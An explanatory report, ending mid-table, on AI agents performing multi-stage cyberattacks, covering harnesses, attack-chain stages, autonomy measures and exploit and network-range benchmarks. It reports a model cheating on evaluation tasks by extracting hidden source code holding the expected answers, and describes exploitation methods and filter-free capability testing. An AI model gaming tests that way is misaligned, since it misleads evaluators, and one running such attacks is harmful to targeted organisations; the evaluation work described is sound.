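# AI systems that carry out multi-stage attacks without continuous human direction: exploiting software and modelling organisations

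## What it means for an AI system to carry out a long task unattended

Breaking into the computers of a company or public body is usually a long task. The intruders find a way in, learn how the organisation works, take over more machines and accounts, and then reach the data or controls they came for. People have long used programs to speed up single steps. AI models that write code and operate other software can carry out several steps in a row, and a growing number of tests, company reports and investigations cover how far they get when people step in rarely or not at all.

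An operation of this kind depends on two abilities. The first is turning a software flaw into an exploit, meaning code or input that uses the flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. The second is building an organisational model, a structured record of an organisation's people, roles, machines, accounts, permissions, suppliers and valuable data, and of the links among them. An exploit gives an intruder access to a particular system, and the model helps the intruder work out which systems are worth accessing. Neither ability is much use to an AI system that loses track of its task after twenty minutes. The ability to sustain a long task has little to do with attacks as such, since AI systems also use it to repair software and compile market research.

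### The agent and its harness

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does these things. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and returns everything to the model, which produces the next request. Some researchers call the harness a "scaffold", as does *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes its measurements of how long a task AI models can handle.

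Suppose an online shop charges some customers the wrong amount, and its owner asks an agent to find and fix the fault. The agent first plans to reproduce the error, find the code responsible and change it. It runs the shop's existing tests and they all pass, so they evidently miss the case. It revises the plan and writes a new test, an order of 100 euros with two discounts of 10%. Under the shop's rules, discounts are added together, so the total should be 80 euros. The program returns 81, because it takes 10% off the price and then 10% off what remains. The agent corrects the calculation and runs all the tests again. The new test passes, but an old test for invoices fails. The agent reads the invoice code and finds that an earlier programmer had added a separate correction for the same error. It removes that correction and runs the tests once more, and they all pass.

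Nobody could have planned the invoice step at the start, because it was discovered only through the first repair. METR similarly describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

That kind of remembering is difficult for a language model because the text it works from, its working memory, has a maximum length. On a long job, file contents, error messages and test results accumulate until the harness has to drop or shorten the oldest. Most harnesses for long tasks therefore keep a written record outside the model, often just a file of notes and a to-do list. In the shop's case, three lines might be enough: discounts add up; the discount calculation is now correct; the invoice code had its own correction, which has been removed. An agent can read those lines and carry on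 even after everything in its working memory has been replaced. If a line is wrong, the agent will continue from the error without the evidence that could have exposed it.

A harness may also divide the work among several agents. One agent, the planner, holds the goal and the task list, and gives single tasks to worker agents, each with a fresh working memory. One worker might look for every place in the shop's code that uses the discount calculation while another runs the tests. Each returns a short report, so the planner doesn't have to read the thousands of lines behind it. This saves memory and time, but it makes the planner depend on the reports, and it can end up treating a mistake that a worker reports confidently as a fact in its plan.

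Because so much depends on the harness, a test result reflects both the model and the harness. Before its scored runs, METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. If an evaluator skips that work, a poor score may only reflect a poor harness, and an attacker who spends more time on the harness could get better results from the same model.

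### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain: a sequence of stages, each depending on earlier ones, from first contact with a target to the attacker's aim. Their schemes differ in the number and the names of the stages. In plain words:

1. The attacker chooses a target and studies it from outside: which machines face the internet, what software they run, who works there.
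2. The attacker gains initial access, the first foothold inside the target's systems, by means of an exploit, a stolen password or spear phishing (a deceptive message written for one particular recipient).
3. The attacker secures the foothold, so that a restart or a new password does not end the intrusion.
4. From inside, the attacker looks around and fills in the organisational model: which accounts exist, what each may do, where the valuable data sits.
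5. The attacker seeks privileged access, meaning administrator-level control of a network or cloud account.
6. The attacker goes from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation, which specialists call lateral movement.
7. The attacker collects the data and copies it out, or encrypts it for ransom, or does whatever other damage was the aim.

Real intrusions seldom follow such a list in order. An attacker who captures a new account can see machines that were hidden before, and has to start looking around again from there. An attack therefore resembles the repair of the shop's program, where the result of one step determines what the next can be. The work is harder to check, though. Some steps have a clear test, since a password either opens an account or does not. Other steps have no such test, and an intruder gets no error message if the customer records are five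 years out of date, or if the defenders noticed the break-in an hour ago and are watching.

### How much is left to people

"Unattended" is a matter of degree, and four degrees cover most cases.

- **A person does each step.** The AI model explains an error message or writes a piece of code, and the person decides what to do with it.
- **A person approves each step.** The agent proposes an action and the harness holds it until someone agrees.
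- **A person intervenes at a few decision points.** The agent works alone in between, and stops, say, before it leaves the first machine or before it copies data out.
- **A person sets only the goal.** Everything after that, including what to do when the plan fails, is up to the agent.

A human decision point is a moment when the operation waits for a person to choose or approve the next step. Whether it waits depends mostly on a setting in the harness. The same model can work at any of the four degrees, and an operator can move from approving each step to setting only the goal in an afternoon, without any advance in AI. People also reduce their oversight without meaning to. Someone who has agreed to two hundred sensible proposals in a row may start approving them without reading them.

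Reports on AI-run attacks tend to express the AI system's degree of independence as one of three numbers: the share of the work it did, the number of human decision points, or the length of its longest run without a person. These measures can indicate different degrees of independence for the same operation, as the following three invented operations show.

| Operation | Share of actions by the agent | Human decision points | Longest unattended run |
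|---|---|---|---|
| A. An operator approves each move to a new machine | 98% | 20 | 3 hours |
| B. A person breaks in by hand, then leaves the agent to search and copy | 60% | 1 | 40 hours |
| C. A person names the target and the agent does the rest, fast | 100% | 0 | 25 minutes |

Operation B looks the least independent by share of work and the most independent by length of run, while operation C is the reverse. Share of work counts actions, many of them trivial, so a person responsible for one action in a thousand may still have made the choice that mattered. The number of decision points counts an absent-minded click the same as a decision that took an hour of thought. Length of run can be badly misleading because it depends on speed. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a better agent may well have a shorter run. The number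 of decision points comes closest to what "unattended" ought to mean, provided that the report also describes what the person decided at each.

### Why a worm is a different thing

Attack software has long been able to run without a person. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, and the first to cause widespread disruption on the internet did so in 1988. By all three of the numbers above, a worm is completely independent, because it does all of the work, never waits for a person, and may run for years.

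A worm cannot form a new plan, however. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The exploit failed on patched machines, and the worm could not diagnose the failure or look for another way in. It also checked for a certain web address, and it stopped spreading when a security researcher registered that address. NotPetya, which spread a month later, was more versatile because it combined exploits with passwords taken from machines it had already infected, but its developers had programmed that route in advance. An agent that meets a patched machine can read the error, search the documents on a machine it already controls, find a supplier's account named in one of them and try that instead, even if nobody foresaw the document or the supplier.

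Worms still have some advantages over AI agents. They are small, repeat each step the same way every time, and need nothing from outside. An agent needs a running AI model, either on the servers of a company that can cut it off or on the attacker's own costly hardware, and its steps sometimes fail simply because of a bad choice. These failures matter more as the chain of steps gets longer.

### The arithmetic of long chains

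If a task requires all *n* of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. One cyber range (a simulated network built for practising or measuring attacks) has 32 steps. A system that is 95% reliable at each step would therefore complete it about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it would complete it about 72% of the time, nearly four times as often, although the difference in reliability would be hard to notice in a single step.

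Second tries help even more. If an agent with a 95% chance of success at each step notices every failure and tries again once with the same chance, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or once in 400. All 32 steps then succeed about 92% of the time. The loop matters so much to long tasks because the agent must read the result of an action before it can retry a failed step.

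Both conditions on that second try are demanding, and the gain shrinks quickly without them.

| Assumption about each of the 32 steps | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% reliable, no second try | 19% |
| 99% reliable, no second try | 72% |
| 95% reliable, one independent second try after every failure | 92% |
| The same, but the agent notices only half of its failures | 43% |
| The same, every failure noticed, but a second try works only half the time | 44% |

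The next-to-last line describes an agent that writes down a wrong machine name and bases later steps on it. The last line describes a failure with a lasting cause, such as missing knowledge, which will still be missing on the second try. In an attack, a failed attempt can also set off an alarm, which prevents any second try.

Dependence between steps can work in the attacker's favour. Suppose an agent gets every step right on 95% of networks and every step wrong on the other 5%. Each step is still 95% reliable, but the agent completes the whole chain 95% of the time, because its failures all fall on the same few networks. The simple formula also applies only when there is a single route, and on a real network an intruder who fails at one machine may get in through another. The 19% figure is therefore the success rate when errors are independent and nothing repairs them, not a forecast for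 any actual agent.

An attacker can also repeat the entire operation. If each run succeeds 30% of the time and the runs are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). This estimate roughly holds for an attacker who targets ten different companies and is content to breach any of them, but not for one who attacks the same bank ten times. If the 30% is an average over targets that the agent always defeats and targets that it never defeats, every run against the same bank will end the same way, and the chance of success stays at 30%.

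In METR's data on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had even odds on each of the mixed tasks, a single run would succeed half the time overall. If every task had those same odds, ten independent runs would produce at least one success in 99.9% of cases. Because the agent always fails on about a third of the tasks, the figure for ten runs is about 67%.

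### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how long a task AI agents can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that length was chosen because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

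METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The suite has more than a hundred tasks, some of them in cybersecurity. The professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a newly hired contractor two hours. Someone who knows the project might need far less time.

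In the 2025 study, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 was around 110 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing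 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results from a revised set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so this latest figure is less certain than those for earlier models. METR vouched for its older suite only up to 16 hours.

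A time horizon of 16 hours refers to how long a task would take a human, not how long an agent runs alone. The agent may finish in a fraction of that time. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many agents could divide them up. By the same reasoning, checking ten thousand machines for one known flaw is a short task, however long the whole check takes.

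A system is also far from dependable on tasks at its 50% horizon. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of a task, a 50% chance of success at 16 hours would mean 80% at about five hours, 90% at under two and a half hours and 99% at about 14 minutes. The real curve may have a different shape, but its 80% point is close to this estimate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, an author and investor, puts METR's 80% value for Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR does expect horizons at high reliability to rise at a similar rate.

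Then there is the choice of tasks. METR's older suite consists of self-contained, clearly specified problems that a computer can score, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier ones. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in the original study got above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. Those were the models of early 2025, and the level will have risen a good deal, but later figures from actual workplaces still fall short of the chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working on the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Even odds therefore lie at a few hours at most, against a work week on METR's new set. Kelly Hong of the research institute Epoch AI tried six models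 on real tasks from the institute's work, and none met its standard for an employee, as she reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and he compares it with extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, which would have been a stricter test. OpenAI's data alone are enough to show that the extrapolations are higher, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

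Judgment accounts for part of the gap. METR's November tasks included some that a computer cannot score, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. They are improving at these tasks too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

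Attacks contain both kinds of work. Whether an exploit runs or a password opens an account is as easy to check as anything in METR's suite, so the steep trend is probably the better guide for those stages. Choosing what is worth stealing, or telling from small signs that the defenders have noticed, is closer to the work on which agents still disappoint. The value of a 50% success rate also depends on the consequences of failure. Someone who sends agents against a thousand small firms can accept that half the runs will fail. Against a single well-guarded target, a failed run leaves traces, the defenders close the way in, and the next run starts from a worse position.

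## Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws

Exploits are easy to test because a computer can usually check whether they run. Scores have risen steeply since early 2025, but scores from different tests are hard to compare. Making an exploit takes several kinds of work, and in each test the agent starts with some of that work already done.

### From flaw to exploit

The search for a flaw starts with a suspicion, often from reading the code. A reader might notice, for example, that a program copies a visitor's name into a space meant for 64 letters without checking its length. Other suspicions come from fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of malformed input until it crashes. The next step is to confirm the flaw by finding an input that triggers it every time. Many suspected flaws fail this test, for example because another part of the program rejects long names first.

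A confirmed flaw may only crash the program. To gain control, the attacker has to influence what the overlong name overwrites in memory. That can give the attacker a limited ability, called a primitive, such as reading memory that should be off limits. The attacker uses one primitive to obtain a stronger one, until the program runs code the attacker has chosen. Modern systems make this harder by loading programs at random memory addresses, so that an attacker can't predict where anything is, and by running risky code in a sandbox, a walled-off area with little access to the rest of the machine.

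The attacker then has to make the exploit reliable. If it works one time in five, it may crash the program the other four times, and somebody may notice. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) points out that an attacker may get only one attempt. An attack also often needs more than one flaw. Taking over a computer through its browser, for instance, may require one flaw to run code inside the browser's sandbox, another to get out of it and a third to gain administrator rights.

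In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that started from a five-line input for V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On the version of V8 that people use, the input produced only a harmless error. The agent worked out the underlying mistake and rewrote the input so that V8 read a little memory it should not have. It then extended this to reading any memory, and finally made V8 run a command with higher privileges. The researchers had switched off address randomisation and the sandboxes. With these defences back on, the agent no longer got that far.

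### Why a published fix helps an attacker

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's vendor does not yet know about. An n-day is a flaw that has been disclosed but not yet fixed on every machine. N-days are much easier to exploit because the fix shows where the flaw was.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has more than 40 million lines of code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). Most of those lines are of no use to an attacker looking for a zero-day. A security fix, however, may change only a dozen lines. In patch comparison, the attacker compares the software before and after the fix to work out which flaw the vendor repaired. If the new version checks the length of a name and the old one doesn't, the attacker knows what kind of input to try, and can confirm the flaw by finding an input that crashes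 only the old version. Patch comparison doesn't make it any easier to turn the flaw into an exploit that gains control and works reliably.

An n-day is useful only while machines still run the old version, and many do for a long time. *php2shell*, an account by the security firm Hacktron of two flaws in the web language PHP, lists outdated components, fear of downtime and lack of staff or money among the reasons some systems stay vulnerable for months or years.

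### Capture-the-flag tasks and AISI's time horizons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tests them on capture-the-flag tasks. Each task hides a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and submitting it proves that the model got in. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, averaged over five runs. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. Each run could use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The tasks test skills in isolation, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent can combine them.

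AISI also measures time horizons, as METR does for software work, but at an 80% success rate and only on tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

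It is impossible to say how far above, because AISI, like METR, has too few hard tasks for the newest models. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with older models. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relies on estimates for the others. The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust, since leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

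### Known flaws on ordinary servers

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested agents on servers designed to be more realistic than capture-the-flag puzzles. An ordinary server runs several programs, most of them secure, so they placed vulnerable programs alongside others without known flaws. They chose 30 publicly known flaws from 2015 to 2025, each of which lets an outsider run code on the machine, and built ten servers around each flaw. Half of the 300 servers ran one program without known flaws beside the vulnerable one, and the other half ran three. An agent received the server's address and some general security tools, and had to gain control of a command line within a fixed limit, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps.

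Of the 19 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, with 69.3% on the servers that had one sound program and 68.7% on those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), came third with 53.3% and 51.3%. The lowest rate was 10.7%, from a model from September 2024. All 19 models date from December 2025 or earlier, so the top score is weak evidence of what current models could do.

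The scoring was generous because each model had three attempts at each server and needed only one success. An agent with a 30% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt would score about 66%.

The tools matter more because they included Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits. Gemini broke into one server through a flaw disclosed three months after its training data ended, and it could do so because Metasploit already contained the exploit. Luo and colleagues therefore measured whether an agent can identify the vulnerable program, then choose and set up a published exploit. Many real break-ins require only that. Writing an exploit is a different skill, so the 69.3% is not comparable with scores from tests of exploit writing.

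Finding a flaw seems to be harder for less capable agents than exploiting it. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five open-source agents on 50 web flaws, once with an accurate description of each flaw and once without. The agents exploited up to 90% of the flaws when given the descriptions but found only about half without them, mostly because they misread the output of their own scans.

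A newer test removes both the description and the published answers. BB Arena, a small commercial site that also sells practice systems for training AI, built 100 private web targets from its own security research. Agents get no source code or hints, and a target counts only if the agent completes all four stages of the attack. In the 25 November 2026 version of BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, Claude Opus 5 leads with 22 targets, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 21.

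### ExploitGym

The largest public test of writing exploits is ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues built from 898 real flaws that vendors have since fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It therefore does not have to find the flaw or confirm that it exists. It has two hours and one attempt to run code it is not authorised to run, and it proves success by submitting a flag. A second AI system then reads the record of the run to judge whether the agent used the assigned flaw. In the main experiment, the target's standard defences and the filters that AI developers use to block misuse were both off.

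| Model | Exploited the assigned flaw | Captured the flag by any flaw | Exploited the assigned flaw with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues use the first column as their measure, which suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. An attacker would prefer the second column, where the two leading models are almost level. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags through flaws nobody had pointed out to it, usually because it found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it had been given.

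The last column shows that the defences still stopped 71% of Claude Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. The researchers repeated only the tasks that had succeeded without defences, so these counts may be slightly low.

Claude Opus 4.6 had found nearly everything it would find within 30 minutes. When the researchers allowed six hours, Claude Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours. The newer model's advantage is thus partly that it can keep a long task going. Mythos Preview's runs were less independent than the others. Anthropic carried them out, a Claude model judged them, and the agent had an additional file of instructions. Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts, which does not match the paper.

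Running GPT-5.5 on all 898 tasks cost about $31,000, or about $260 for each exploit of an assigned flaw. With OpenAI's usual filters switched on, 88% of runs were blocked before the agent used any tools, and the rest did not get beyond initial exploration. The scores therefore show what a model can do for someone who is trusted by the developer or who gets past the filters.

### Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos Preview

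Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and claimed that within weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and browser. It gave access only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

The claim covers both finding and exploiting flaws, but the evidence for exploiting them is much better. Besides AISI's tests and ExploitGym, that evidence includes ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 fixed flaws in V8. Agents do get the fix in this benchmark, so it tests whether they can exploit n-days. V8's sandbox stays on. A program scores the exploits and replays the advanced ones with different memory layouts to expose those that worked by luck. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview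 ran code of its choice in 21 of the 41 cases, counting all its attempts. No other model did so in any case on the same harness. Anthropic ran its own models, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and the records of the runs.

For one flaw from 2023, the model wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while every public exploit worked only some of the time. Lee recalled discussing the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and said the two had dropped it as too complex. No published description of the technique existed for the model to copy.

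Anthropic's test on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, has had less outside checking. In a simulation, the model exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model. The real thefts from these contracts all became public after every tested model's training data ended. Anthropic helped design the test, ran it and scored it, but has published the test harness and data for others to use.

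Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers outside reports on how well Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. That surge coincided with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, the model found one real flaw of low severity and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

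Epoch AI concludes that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws (with 90% confidence, between three and 13 months), and that its lead in finding them is unclear. That seems right. Outsiders have confirmed a large advance in exploit writing, and Anthropic's partners have confirmed many real flaws in their own software, but Anthropic is still the only source for the total of thousands of flaws.

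### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI ranks the dangers of its models in its Preparedness Framework. The second-highest cyber level, High, applies to a model that can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or can substantially help with complex and stealthy intrusions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out the highest level, Critical, for its upcoming model Astra. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that designation.

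According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The level differs from High in breadth and independence. The description allows for a person to make a few of the decisions, and it does not require the model to choose a victim, understand an organisation or stay hidden once inside.

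The designation is OpenAI's judgment of its own model against its own threshold. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided to limit access to the model's strongest cyber functions and warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work by mistake.

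### The Linux run of October 2026

Six weeks later, in mid-October, OpenAI produced a public example of work on that scale, using several groups of agents to find and exploit flaws in the current Linux kernel. One group picked out the 7% of the code, close to three million lines, that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. Another searched that code for 12 hours and returned 2,308 possible flaws. A third tried to trigger each of them on isolated machines and succeeded with 1,724. Further agents then wrote exploits against a standard desktop system with its usual protections on. OpenAI ended up with working exploits for 948 separate flaws, at about $1,280 each.

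ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* attributes the run to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI presented on 5 November. The company also claims this model improves on GPT-5.6 Cyber by 51% on ExploitGym. That is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of the tasks, or from 50% to 76%.

The flaws were zero-days, so no fix was available as a guide. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that were new to them and to the outside specialists they consulted. However, all 948 exploits turn an ordinary user of a machine into its administrator, so an attacker would first need access to that machine. The numbers are OpenAI's, though Linux's maintainers have partly confirmed them. According to Help Net Security, the maintainers had adopted fixes for 61 of the flaws within ten days, and another 43 had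 provisional fixes.

### From a test score to a threat

A model may have seen the solutions to a test in its training data. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tests agents on three public practice machines and acknowledges that the training data may include guides to all three, so solving a machine does not prove that the agent reasoned. Memorisation can explain some high scores on older tests, but it can't explain the Linux zero-days or the V8 flaw that GPT-5.4 exploited, which a Google system reported only after that model's training data ended.

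The choice of targets raises some scores and lowers others. Luo and colleagues kept only flaws that they could reproduce reliably and that gave full control, so their 69.3% overstates the chance of breaking into a server picked at random, which may have no such flaw. ExploitGym lowers scores by including flaws that can't be exploited in the required way. Its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of its flaws can be, even with defences off. On that estimate, Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks but about 27% of the solvable ones.

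False findings cause more trouble for defenders than for attackers. In an early run on Linux, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the assigned one. Such an exploit works just as well for an attacker, but it fails someone preparing a fix because it provides no evidence about the assigned flaw. OpenAI has security researchers review every exploit and fix before sending them to the maintainers. An attacker can skip that review, try every exploit on a copy of the software and keep whatever works.

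Rehearsing on a copy helps less when the real target differs from it. In ExploitGym an agent can also reset the target after a failed attempt, which it can't do with a company's server. Hacktron tested how well models cope with such differences by giving five of them the same working exploit for the PHP flaws and having them adapt it to an isolated copy of a website configured as in real use. Claude Mythos 5.1 needed about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol a little over six. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, ran code on its own test copy but had not broken into the target after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step.

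Open-weight models may still be able to do such work, since this was one firm's trial on one target and DeepSeek's model ranks near the top of BB Arena's list. In its own cyber tests, AISI found an open-weight model only four to seven months behind the frontier.

PHP runs on roughly 69% of the websites whose server-side language can be identified, and attackers began scanning for the two flaws as soon as they became public. Yet by 26 October there was no convincing public evidence of large-scale break-ins. Hacktron's two explanations are that stolen data is hard to turn into money and that the models best able to adapt the exploit to each new target are the ones whose developers vet and monitor their users.

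## Tests of whole attacks on networks

A working exploit gives an attacker access to one machine, and most machines in a company hold nothing worth stealing. Evaluators therefore build practice networks and measure how far each agent gets from the first machine towards the valuable ones. These tests include work that tests of single flaws leave out, especially choosing among machines and moving between them.

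### Why a chain is harder than its parts

An agent attacking a network may find information that is useful only on another machine. For example, it might find the password for an account called "backup" in the settings file of an internal wiki. The account gives no access to anything on the wiki's server, but six hours and several machines later, the agent reaches a storage server that accepts it. By then the harness has cleared the settings file from the model's working memory, so the agent can log in only if it saved the password and retrieves it.

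The agent may also have used those six hours badly. It has to decide for itself when to give up on a machine, and a machine it can never break into looks much like one that needs another hour of work.

An agent can score low on a network because it lacks a skill or because it loses track of the attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that one can't tell which was responsible from the point where the agent stalls.

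### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI introduced its two best-known cyber ranges in a paper by Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections, and its attack path has 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and its attack path has seven. In both, the agent starts with access to the network and works without human help.

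The 32 steps are checkpoints along a mostly fixed route. As TechInformed describes it, the agent first explores the network and breaks into a web application, then steals passwords and moves to other machines. Later it takes apart a compiled program to see how it works, and attacks a command-and-control server, which intruders use to direct the machines they have taken over. Finally it tampers with the system that builds the company's software, and copies out the data. The later checkpoints take longer and need more specialised knowledge.

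Folkerts and colleagues compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, average progress on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. The best single run reached 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged less than 1.5 steps, and no run got past the third step.

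The effect of the token budget matters because anyone can increase the budget without skill and for little money. AISI calculates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Extra tokens help some models more than others. The open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled with most of the steps remaining.

The paper gives an estimate of 14 hours for a human expert to complete The Last Ones, while AISI's later publications give its current estimate of 20 hours for the same 32 steps. The record run completed 22 steps, which account for only about six of the 14 hours in the older estimate because so much of the work is near the end.

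### The first complete runs

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI gave it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and it succeeded in three. It averaged 22 steps, equal to the earlier record for a single run. Since three runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16 over all its attempts. Much of the new model's lead came from the runs that continued past the middle of the path.

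The same version failed on Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI reported in its study of time horizons that a later version of the model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

| Model on The Last Ones | Complete runs out of 10 | Average steps |
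|---|---|---|
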